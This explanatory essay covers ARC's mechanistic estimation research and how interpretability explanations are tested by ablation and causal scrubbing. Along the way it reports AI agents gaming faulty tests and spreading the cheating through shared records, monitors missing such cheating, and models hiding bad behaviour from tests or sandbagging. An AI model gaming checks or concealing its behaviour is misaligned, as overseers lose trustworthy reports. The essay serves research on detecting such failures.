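Without an explanation, 256 true outputs are as surprising as 256 heads in a row. The final gate explains much of this surprise. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, so each true output carries only log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise instead of 1. Specifying that the gate is an OR and not an AND takes 1 bit.

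The next step is to compare the two halves position by position. Where the eight inputs enter, one half has a NOT gate exactly where the other doesn't. Further along, the NOT gates match. There are 15 pairs of positions, so recording this comparison takes 15 bits. Because of this pattern, corresponding signals tend to disagree. Their correlation is −1 at the inputs and, if the AND and OR gates are treated as random, halves with each layer of gates, down to −1/8 at the final OR. Two signals that tend to disagree are less likely to both be false, so the chance of a true output rises from 75% to about 78%. The resulting saving barely exceeds the 15 bits.

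Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Stating this takes 7 more bits and fully explains the circuit's output. "Not (x and y)" means the same as "(not x) or (not y)", so swapping the gates and negating the inputs makes one half the negation of the other. The circuit therefore computes "A or not A", which is always true.

Researchers can also tell when to stop looking for a better explanation. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random and then fixed the 7 gates and 15 NOT positions of the bottom half, plus the final gate, to get the desired behaviour. That makes 23 binary choices, which matches the explanation's total, so there is no reason to expect a better one. For a neural network, training takes the place of the designer. If a network has memorized some facts, and no explanation has a lower total than a table of those facts, the table is a good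 enough explanation.

ARC hoped that an algorithm could find explanations by gradually reducing total surprise, much as training reduces a network's errors. The circuit suggests one difficulty, because noticing its pattern of NOT gates was essential but lowered total surprise by only 0.08 bits. A search that kept only large improvements would have discarded the pattern.

### Matching random sampling

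ARC now mostly uses a simpler test, which measures how accurate an estimate is for a given amount of computation. The baseline is random sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling works well for common behaviours and badly for rare ones.

Suppose a program checks a model's outputs for catastrophes and raises an alarm only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the model and the program shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of an alarm is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this probability by sampling alone would take around 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million in total.

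In 2025 ARC turned this idea into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It says that every network architecture M has an estimator G, and that for any weights θ there is an explanation π, with a length at most proportional to the number of weights, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

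Here x is a random input, and c is a second random input that works like a question about the network. The left-hand side is the estimator's average squared error. The right-hand side is the squared error expected from averaging 1/ε² random samples, and G is allowed only about as much time as running those samples would take. With ε = 0.01, for instance, G is compared with an average over 10,000 runs. If the network outputs yes half the time, that average is typically off by half a percentage point, and G has to do at least as well.

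Without c, the explanation could contain the answer, and G could copy it. An explanation can't contain the answers to a huge number of possible questions, so it has to describe something that helps with all of them.

ARC argues for the principle roughly as follows. Suppose a circuit with 100 inputs looks as if it should output 1 half the time, but actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference is too large to be chance, there must be a reason for it, and the explanation can include that reason. But if only the first 10 inputs matter, there are only 1,024 different cases, and 49% could easily be luck. The explanation can then include the fact that the other 90 inputs are irrelevant, and the estimator can check the 1,024 cases.

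Whether such estimates can replace proof depends on a philosophical assumption, the no-coincidence principle, that surprising mathematical facts always have an explanation. The history of mathematics gives the principle some support, and researchers have tried to make it precise enough to test. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes a class of wide networks as a test case for a formal version, because their outputs are nearly independent.

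ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling even on networks with little structure will far outperform it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. Matching sampling may therefore be a more useful goal than it sounds for a method that is supposed to find one-in-a-billion failures.

### What counts as mechanistic

The principle also requires G to be mechanistic, because otherwise sampling would nearly satisfy it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimate is deduced from the network's structure, while sampling generalizes from examples. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the researcher Michael Winer describes the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

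In Winer's example, each number below 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers, and 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator assumes an average of 0 for the unchecked numbers, because there is no known reason to expect one score more than the other, and the 1,000 results don't change that assumption. Its estimate is therefore 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The mechanistic estimate is much better here, because the Riemann hypothesis implies that the scores cancel almost as well as coin flips would, so the true average is very close to zero.

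The same caution is a disadvantage when the examples really are typical. If a network outputs 1 on every input, 100 runs are enough to guess this by sampling. A mechanistic estimator that starts with an estimated average of 0 will stay close to 0 until it is given an explanation of why the output is always 1.

ARC accepts this because a capable AI system might recognize tests and behave well in all of them but badly elsewhere. A method that generalizes from the tests would miss the bad behavior however many tests there were. Winer applies the rule to every part of the network as well as the whole. If two neurons are correlated in 100 examples, a mechanistic estimator is not allowed to assume that they are correlated in general.

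The lack of a definition of "mechanistic" is awkward, especially now that AI systems do much of the mathematics, because an AI system told to find a mechanistic estimator can't check whether it has succeeded. *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by FAR.AI, presents the matching sampling principle as a possible route to a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but the principle itself uses the word "mechanistic".

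ARC spent about six months on a way around this. After n samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/n, so its sum over all n grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum, which requires its squared error to shrink slightly faster than 1/n. AI systems could then have searched for estimators with this purely formal property. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conjecture is very likely false. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related statement, and ARC verified the counterexample in Lean.

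The matching sampling principle survives because it requires only that estimates do as well as sampling. But a simple formal substitute for "mechanistic" now looks less likely. Some cleverly spaced kinds of sampling also have a finite sum, so a finite sum wouldn't have shown that a method was mechanistic even if the conjecture had been true. Hilton and colleagues say the work took about a person-year and was a strategic mistake, because they should have expected that AI systems would soon be able to solve such a well-defined problem.

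### Explanations that nobody reads

ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations. They would be written in a formal language, could be as large as the network, and might be just as incomprehensible. A program would read them and produce the estimates. Most interpretability researchers, by contrast, look for features and circuits that people can name.

The discussion below *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) gives an example from chess. Suppose a chess program deliberately plays badly in certain positions. Anyone who used an explanation of the program to estimate its chance of winning would get a lower number in those positions, because the explanation has to include whatever normally makes the program win. This would happen even though the explanation would never contain the sentence "it isn't trying to win". Similarly, if a model were planning to take control, people would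 see a jump in the estimated probability that an investigation would find something terrible, rather than a description of the plan.

The number may be enough for someone who wants a warning, but it would not help much with a scientific question such as how the program chooses its moves.

### Random networks

ARC has had most of its success with networks that have random weights, as every network does before training. These networks have learned nothing, so the estimator doesn't have to be given an explanation of them.

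The main method is easiest to see for a single neuron that computes max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow the standard bell curve. The sum inside the brackets also follows a bell curve, centred on 0, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of max(0, z) for such a z is

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1.99,$$

so we know the neuron's average output without running it once. In the next layer the calculation becomes approximate, because the inputs no longer follow bell curves exactly and are no longer independent. The estimator therefore keeps track of how much they vary, how they vary in pairs, and how they vary in larger groups. These quantities are called cumulants, and the method is called cumulant propagation. Including more of them makes the estimate more accurate and slower.

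The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks of a fixed depth with n neurons per layer, its best estimator is about n times faster than sampling at the same accuracy. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. It did even better on rare events. Taking N samples gives almost no information about an event with a probability far below 1/N. With a similar amount of arithmetic, the estimator sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events 100 times less likely than 1/N.

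These figures count arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had tried hard to optimize the code. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper.

Other results are about problems that don't involve neural networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) covers, for example, random logic puzzles, where the aim is to estimate what share of all true/false assignments satisfies a random list of conditions. The mechanistic methods were competitive with sampling here too.

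### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In summer 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a contest to find better estimation methods. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes how programs receive the weights of random networks and estimate their average outputs. According to the contest page of AIcrowd, which hosts it, the score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, but using less than half the budget does not improve the score further. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, and unlimited help from language models, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

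In the first phase, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, the best methods instead tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes how one team started with an analytic estimator that tracked how neurons vary in pairs, but found that it lost to ordinary sampling. The team then switched to an improved sampler, which ran the network on both x and −x for every input x so that some of the errors cancelled. This sampler scored 23 times better than the analytic estimator.

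jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveys the contestants' reports with help from a language model. The most promising new mechanistic entry kept a compressed record of how neurons vary in groups of four. It reduced the error of a standard version of cumulant propagation by 77%, but its error was still nearly eight times that of a sampler with carefully spaced inputs.

This shows that good enough estimators are hard to find, even for random networks and with $50,000 in prizes. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only that such estimators exist, and ARC had already said that its methods broke down with depth. The survey also makes the two approaches look less distinct, because several of the leading samplers used the network's structure too, for example by finding and skipping neurons that almost never activate. In practice, the best tool for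 a deep network may be a mixture of the two that ARC wouldn't call mechanistic.

For the second phase, which closed on 17 October, the organizers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, partly to give cumulant methods a better chance.

### Trained networks

The goal is to explain trained networks, and ARC has very few results on these so far. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC has put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights, but has failed.

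"Fully understands" here means that the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied, as with the 23 bits of the circuit. Hilton considers matching sampling an easier target, but would still call it a major breakthrough for most of the larger networks in the collection. This is a much higher standard than the compact proofs had to meet. The cubic proof's 95.3% was impressive as a guarantee, but it would be a poor estimate for networks that are almost always right.

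Trained networks are harder because cumulant propagation starts from bell curves and tracks only the simplest departures from them. In a random network the more complicated departures are small, but training can make a particular relationship among, say, seven neurons important. There are far too many groups of seven to track them all, so the explanation would have to specify which ones the estimator should track.

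The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction. It would start by explaining the random network, then update the explanation after every step of training, as the network acquires structure. In late 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on a first case but had not solved it. That case is a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained.

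### Can anyone find the explanations?

Christiano divides the programme into two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50% likely.

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt the second bet. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, a short explanation might exist, but nobody could recover it from the weights. ARC proposes to watch training and record each piece of structure as it appears, before anything can hide it. One version of the matching sampling principle requires this to take no longer than a fixed multiple of the training time. If it took as long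 as training, it would double the cost, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

That answer is reasonable, but nobody has shown that it works. Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying structure and giving it to an estimator, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, raised a different problem in a series of posts that Hilton (2025) recommends in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. Some of what a model does has no explanation inside the model. For example, it completes "Reykjavik is the capital of" with "Iceland" because its training data contained that fact. Researchers have to take such facts as given when they explain the model. But if they may also take "the model behaves well whenever people test it" as given, the explanation is useless for safety. Matolcsi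 saw no clear way to separate the facts that researchers may take as given from those they must explain.

The opposite mistake is to explain too much. A model may have learned that ice floats and that pipes burst in winter, but not that both happen because water expands as it freezes. A search rewarded for deeper explanations could run out of computing power on physics the model hasn't learned, before finding why the model behaves well. ARC planned at the time to reward the search for explaining the behaviours that matter most, but Matolcsi thought nobody knew how to do this.

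ARC has since changed the plan. Christiano now wants explanations to capture all the structure a model has learned, which removes the need to choose. The estimator would handle the endless unstructured details, and could work out more of them when given more time. Facts about the world would come from data. Winer argues that sampling is safe for this purpose, because nothing has optimized the world to fool us. For example, one can count how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, then estimate mechanistically how the model responds.

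This reply makes the problem clearer but also larger, because ARC now has to explain every part of a trillion-weight model instead of deciding which parts deserve an explanation. The most it has explained so far is 32 weights.

It is also hard to specify what the estimator should estimate. The plan needs a program that recognizes catastrophes, but a model more capable than the program might fool it. ARC would like to detect outputs that look good for unusual reasons, but Winer says nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture.

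The explanations also lack anything like Lean's kernel. The matching sampling principle doesn't require the estimator to check that an explanation is true. The Alignment Research Center considers this acceptable when the explanation comes from a process known to give accurate estimates on average, but it would be a serious problem for explanations from strangers. Suppose somebody claims that the three conditions for a catastrophe are independent, when they always occur together. The estimate would be 10⁻¹⁸ and the true probability 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. People can check estimates of common events against samples, but not estimates of the very rare events that make the method attractive.

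Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete, and thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of AI systems taking control. If the approach is going to fail, Christiano sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, because ARC's claims are now specific enough to test.

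## Can experiments take the place of the proof checker?

Most interpretability researchers test explanations by experiment rather than by proving bounds or calculating estimates. They change something inside a network, measure the effect on its output, and judge the explanation by the result. These experiments work on networks far too large for proofs, and a program can run them without supervision. A library could therefore use them to decide which explanations to accept, if passing them established an explanation in something like the way that passing Lean's kernel establishes a proof.

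### A circuit in GPT-2

The best-studied case is from 2022. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, asked how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the network prefers it to "John" more than 99% of the time. According to their explanation, it works in three steps:

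1. Some attention heads notice that "John" has appeared before.
2. Later heads use this information to turn attention away from "John".
3. The last group, the name movers, copy the name that still gets attention, which is "Mary".

The full circuit contains 26 of the network's 144 heads. A few make the right answer less likely, and others are backups that copy the name only if someone ablates the main name movers.

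To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads outside it. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This average keeps the grammar but loses the information about which name occurs twice. They then measured how far the score of the right name was ahead of the score of the wrong one. The lead was 3.56 in the intact network and 3.10 with only the circuit working, so the circuit retained

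$$\frac{3.10}{3.56} \approx 87\%$$

of the behaviour.

They also found that this number can be misleading. A smaller circuit, without the backups and the heads that push the wrong way, came within 0.1 of the full network's lead, so it did better on the test even though it left out more of the mechanism. The omission shows only when someone also ablates the main name movers. The full network's lead then drops by just 5% because the backups take over, but the smaller circuit has no backups.

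Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test: the circuit and the network must respond alike when the same heads are removed from both. The full circuit passed when the removed heads were chosen at random and when they were whole groups with the same function. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit's lead differ from the network's by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original lead.

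### Swapping and predicting

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, also from 2022, turns an explanation of a network into a list of activation swaps that should make no difference to its performance if the explanation is correct. Suppose a network answers yes if either of the first two numbers in a list is above 3. The explanation is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and C does nothing relevant. The lists (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number above 3, so A's activation from one should work equally well in the other. C's activation can come from any list. The method makes swaps throughout the network at once, choosing at random among those the explanation allows, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

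This test is demanding. The usual account of induction heads, in which one head records the previous word and another looks it up, recovered only 35% of a small model's performance on text where induction should help. Several refinements, such as letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised the figure to 86%.

Written descriptions of features need another kind of test. Researchers give a language model a description, such as "words for the colour blue", and some new text. The model predicts how strongly the feature will activate on each word, and a program compares the predictions with the real activations. This shows whether the description correctly identifies when the feature is active, but not whether the rest of the network uses the feature.

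### The score depends on the experimenter's choices

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the ablation test on the GPT-2 circuit with small changes. They ablated either a head's whole output or only particular connections between heads, and replaced the ablated values with either an average or the value from a single other sentence. In some versions, they also ablated the circuit's own heads at word positions where those heads supposedly have no role. Depending on these choices, the same circuit's score ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

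Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads over all sentences and then divided. Dividing for each sentence first and then averaging gives much higher scores. The scores for individual sentences vary widely, and a few are in the tens of thousands of percent. A very small denominator can produce such numbers. For example, if the network's lead on a sentence is 0.001 and the circuit's is 0.5, the circuit scores 50,000%.

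The problem has persisted. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits on variants of the prompts used to find them, and 125 of its 817 scores fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a circuit with 31 connections whose error rose from 0.267 to about 80 after the researchers added more connections, although a larger circuit should normally be closer to the full network.

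More data would reduce some of this variation, but not the part that comes from the ablation method. Miller and colleagues show why with a tiny network built from a known program that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One of the network's connections carries only the position of each character. Replacing its activation with the value from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same, but replacing it with zero destroys the information. Whether the connection belongs to the correct circuit therefore depends on the ablation method, even though researchers know exactly how the network works.

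They conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines what is being tested. Zeroing activations in GPT-2 tests for the whole mechanism, including whatever determines that a name should come next, while replacing them with averages tests only for the part that picks the name. An exact claim therefore has to include the method, as in "this circuit retains 87% of the lead under this ablation on these sentences". *Position* (2026) goes further and asks researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, such as that a circuit includes every route by which information reaches the output. Lean prints a proof's axioms on request, but an experimenter can rely on an assumption without noticing it.

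### Rival explanations can pass the same test

A network can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". These two algorithms give the same answers, but looking inside the network might show which one it uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could test every possible circuit.

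The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they could read a circuit's neurons as logic gates in 535.8 different ways that were consistent with the activations. This gave more than 45,000 explanations in total, most of which contradicted one another. Starting from the algorithm did not single out one explanation either, because they tried two algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one or the other fitted perfectly under interchange interventions, the test used in causal abstraction.

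As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once did reduce the number. A language model also has to do many things with the same weights, so it may be less ambiguous than these toy networks, though nobody has shown that it is.

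A proof checker's kernel can accept several proofs of one theorem without contradiction, because they all establish the same statement. It would be broken if it accepted both a theorem and its negation. In interpretability, the explanations are themselves the statements, and these tests accept explanations that cannot both be true.

### Explanations that pass do not add up

In Lean, two proved facts always combine:

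```lean
theorem both {P Q : Prop} (hp : P) (hq : Q) : P ∧ Q := ⟨hp, hq⟩
```

Experimental results that hold separately may not hold when combined. Suppose a network has two identical circuits for a task, and either one is enough. Ablating either circuit alone changes nothing, so the claim that the network can do without that circuit passes the test. But ablating both destroys the behaviour.

Scores below 100% are a problem even without duplicates. Redwood Research tested an explanation of a small network that decides whether a sequence of parentheses balances. One claim identified the heads that supply the answer, and two others described how those heads get their information. The first claim recovered 88% of the performance when combined with one of the others and 84% with the other, but all three together recovered only 72%. If the pass mark were 80%, the library would accept both pairs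 but reject their combination. The pairs' shortfalls of 12 and 16 points add up to the combined shortfall of 28. If shortfalls kept adding up at that rate, a combination of ten such results would recover none of the performance.

Adding a true fact to an explanation can also worsen its score. Suppose three heads contribute +3, +2 and −2 to the right answer, for a total of 3. An explanation that mentions only the first head scores 3/3, or 100%. If a researcher correctly adds the second head, the score becomes 5/3, or 167%, and it returns to 100% only when someone adds the third. GPT-2's circuit has heads that, like the third, count against the right answer, and Redwood Research cites them as an example of how its own test can pass an incomplete explanation.

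Researchers could retest every combination of results in a library, but 100 results already make 4,950 pairs. Running a new test each time somebody builds on earlier results would be more practical. This would still fall well short of mathlib, where nobody has to recheck the theorems that a new proof cites.

### Raising the score without understanding

The simplest way to get a perfect ablation score is to put the whole network in the circuit. Researchers prevent this by requiring small circuits, but an AI agent that is rewarded for its score has subtler options. The choices that Miller and colleagues studied include four with two settings each, which makes 16 versions of the test. Suppose a worthless explanation has a 5% chance of passing any one version. If the results were independent, an agent that tried all 16 would find at least one pass with probability

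$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 56\%.$$

Someone can safely try a proof 500 times and keep the one that Lean accepts, because the failed attempts don't affect whether that proof is valid. With experiments, trying a test 16 ways and keeping the best result is a common way for researchers to mislead themselves, since each extra attempt raises the odds that one will look good by chance.

Agents make mistakes in testing even when nobody rewards them for a score. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 circuits from networks trained to follow known programs. For each component, the agent formed a hypothesis, designed an intervention to test it, and decided whether the result supported it. The best agent assigned 79% of the components to the correct category out of five. The stronger models usually formed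 hypotheses that fitted their observations, but often failed to test them properly because their plans were incomplete or their code crashed. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded.

An agent can also get the right answer without the experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 could list heads in the GPT-2 circuit and their jobs from memory, although it never mentioned recognizing the task during its analysis. The researchers then mixed shuffled values into its experimental results, and its explanations got much worse only when the shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mix. It evidently used the evidence to some extent, but no one could tell how much from its final explanations alone.

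Deliberate cheating is a bigger worry when agents share their work, as they would in a library. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed it, so agents could pass only by writing code aimed at the test, which the instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents working alone did this. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

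Rejecting the cheats did not fully stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. The cheating carried over to new problems as well. Warnings from honest agents worked better. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

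Vaid studied only programming, so the rates may be quite different in interpretability. But interpretability has faulty tests too. An ablation test that gives 167% to a more complete explanation is one, and an agent that reports the truth will score worse on it than one that leaves out the inconvenient head. If the library accepts the incomplete explanation, every later agent can read it.

Lean's kernel has also had exploitable bugs, but a proof of 0 = 1 is obviously wrong, so the developers knew at once that something needed fixing. A false explanation that scores 87% looks like any other explanation with that score.

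### How other sciences manage

Biologists and chemists have no proof checker either. Their results depend on the methods they use, rival theories often fit the same data, and some researchers fool themselves or cheat. Both groups still know far more than they did a century ago, because they repeat one another's experiments, predict the results of new ones, and drop explanations that fail. Interpretability researchers could accumulate knowledge in the same way, and demanding certainty might only hold them back.

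The GPT-2 circuit is good evidence for this view. If the network finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues therefore put an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. On such passages the network ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit, but the prediction could easily have failed, and it doesn't depend on any choice of ablation.

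Later work has also corrected earlier work. Miller and colleagues could show what was wrong with the 87% because the original paper described its method. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* checked a head in another model that a published paper had described as attending to the previous word. In 150 ordinary texts, the head gave the previous word the most attention only 42% of the time. The paper also proposes a test that needs no human answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the output. Exchanging weights within the groups of heads from the original GPT-2 paper affected the output much less than doing so within random groups.

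The usual scores can at least rule out bad explanations, because they reliably separate circuits from random choices. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits scored better than each of 100 random sets of connections of the same size.

Several imperfect tests can be much better than one. A test that passes 2% of wrong explanations lets through 10 out of 500, and a second test with the same error rate would reduce these to about 0.2 if its errors were independent of the first's. Independence is hard to achieve. Ablation and causal scrubbing can both overrate an explanation that leaves out heads working against the right answer, so they may well fail together. Testing a prediction on new sentences is a more independent check. Replication by other agents is independent only if they haven't seen the accepted result. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted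 cheat cheated again on a new problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents without any such exposure.

Rival explanations that pass every test may also matter less than they seem. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but predict the same results. Méloux and colleagues accept that explanations needn't be unique if people only want to predict or control a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recommends choosing between rivals using criteria from the philosophy of science. By these criteria, a good explanation predicts data that nobody had when it was proposed. It is also hard to vary, meaning that patching it to fit an awkward result makes it more complicated or less accurate.

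Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, was less hopeful and wrote a few months later, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Shlegeris has since concluded that nobody has produced, or will produce, a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy examples. Shlegeris advises researchers to judge their methods by whether they help with a practical task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with a measurement. A colleague replied that explanations of small networks for modular arithmetic had held up quite well under causal scrubbing.

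Judging by practical results also makes the score harder to game, particularly if the final test differs from the one used for development. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents design statistical models that another AI system could understand from a written summary. The score was the share of questions about a model's behaviour that this system answered correctly. An agent could have cheated by putting the answers in the summary, so the researchers told the agents not to and hid 157 of the 200 questions from them. The new models beat standard ones on the hidden questions too.

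In *Pando* (2026), Claude Code spent about a day improving an agent that works out how other models make decisions. The improved agent was about 6 percentage points more accurate than a simpler method on the kind of case used for development, but only about 2 points more accurate on new kinds. Library maintainers who looked only at the first number would have greatly overestimated the progress.

New experiments on neural networks cost almost nothing, which is a large advantage over experiments on cells and chemicals. A library's maintainers could wait until an agent has submitted an explanation, choose an intervention that nobody has tried, and compare the result with what the explanation predicts. The agent could not prepare for that particular experiment, but it could learn what such experiments tend to look like. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) warns that an agent that knows how its score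 is calculated can tailor its work to the score even when the test data are hidden. The AI monitors in that study, which read the agents' full records to look for cheating, all missed many cases. People would therefore have to keep inventing new kinds of experiment and examine some of the accepted explanations themselves.

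## What would a shared library of network explanations have to contain?

Mathlib users can look up a theorem, see exactly what it assumes, and cite it without reading the proof. To build on the GPT-2 circuit that picks the right name, a researcher has to read the paper, find out how the other heads were ablated, and probably rerun the test before relying on the 87% figure. Most entries in a library of explanations would rest on similar experiments, so the library couldn't copy mathlib exactly, but each feature that makes mathlib usable has a counterpart.

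| What makes mathlib work | What a library of explanations would need |
|---|---|
| One definition of each concept | Agreed meanings for words such as "represents" and "uses" |
| Names that each point to one definition or theorem | References to an exact set of weights and to components within it |
| Statements that list their hypotheses | Claims that give the inputs, the measurement and the error allowed |
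| A kernel that accepts or rejects proofs | A label for the kind of check passed (proof, estimate or experiment) and its cost |
| Logic, which lets any two theorems combine | Rules for combining results and their errors |
| Reviewers, maintainers and engineers | Reviewers, maintainers and engineers |

### Stating a claim exactly

A few of the definitions already exist. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as part of the graph that describes a network's computation. The graph's nodes are components, such as attention heads, or features, and its edges show where information flows. But any part of the graph fits this definition, so a library would also have to define what it means for a circuit to explain a behaviour.

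The verbs in these explanations are harder to define. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have no general way to get from experimental results to formal claims about mechanisms. Information can be present in a network's activations without later layers using it, and a component can affect the output without doing the job that researchers attribute to it. A library could give each kind of claim its own verb and minimum test. `Encodes` might require only that a simple classifier can read the information from the activations, while `Uses` would also require an intervention that changes the information and has the predicted effect.

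The problem of exact references is closer to being solved. The list of layers is called `transformer.h` in GPT-2's code and `model.layers` in Llama's, according to the *nnterp* documentation. Some tools rewrite every model in a common format, but the rewritten models don't quite reproduce the original numbers, so *nnterp* keeps the original code and renames its parts. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) presents a newer tool, interp-engine, which has 34 standard points for reading or changing activations across model architectures. Lin compared its outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found several errors in the other tools. A reference also has to specify the exact weights. A checksum, a short code computed from the weights file, would do this because it changes if any weight does.

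A claim has to specify the measurement too. Lan and colleagues imagine an audit of a model that flags urgent medical cases. The original study measured only the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose an intervention raises the probability of "urgent" from 10% to 20% and of "not urgent" from 20% to 40%, while irrelevant words become less likely. By the study's measure, the intervention makes the model more likely to flag the case. But "not urgent" is still twice as likely as "urgent", so the intervention hasn't changed the choice between them.

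The rule for combining results depends on how they were checked. Suppose 20 claims about the same inputs each fail on at most 5% of them. If all 20 are proved, the share of inputs on which they are guaranteed to hold together is 1 − 20 × 0.05 = 0%. Treating the failures as independent gives an estimate of 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%, which may need revising later. Neither rule works for ablations, as the network with two identical circuits showed, so the library would have to mark ablation results as needing a new test before anyone combines them.

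### A complete entry and an incomplete one

The network that finds the largest of four numbers is among the best understood, so its entry should be easy to fill in. The table shows its entry next to one for a circuit that picks the right name in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about a million times as many weights as the first network.

| Field | Largest of four numbers | Right name in Llama 3.1 8B |
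|---|---|---|
| Weights | One of 151 trained networks, about 8,300 weights | A public file, about 8 billion weights |
| Components | One attention head and the path that bypasses it | A list of heads, feed-forward layers and connections |
| Inputs | All 64⁴ lists, equally likely | Sentences generated from templates |
| Mechanism | The head attends to large numbers and copies them | Partly empty: a job for some heads, in words |
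| Claim | Accuracy of at least 95.3% | The circuit keeps a certain share of the model's preference |
| Kind of check | Proof | Experiment |
| Cost of the check | About 2²⁵ operations | Running the model on the test sentences |
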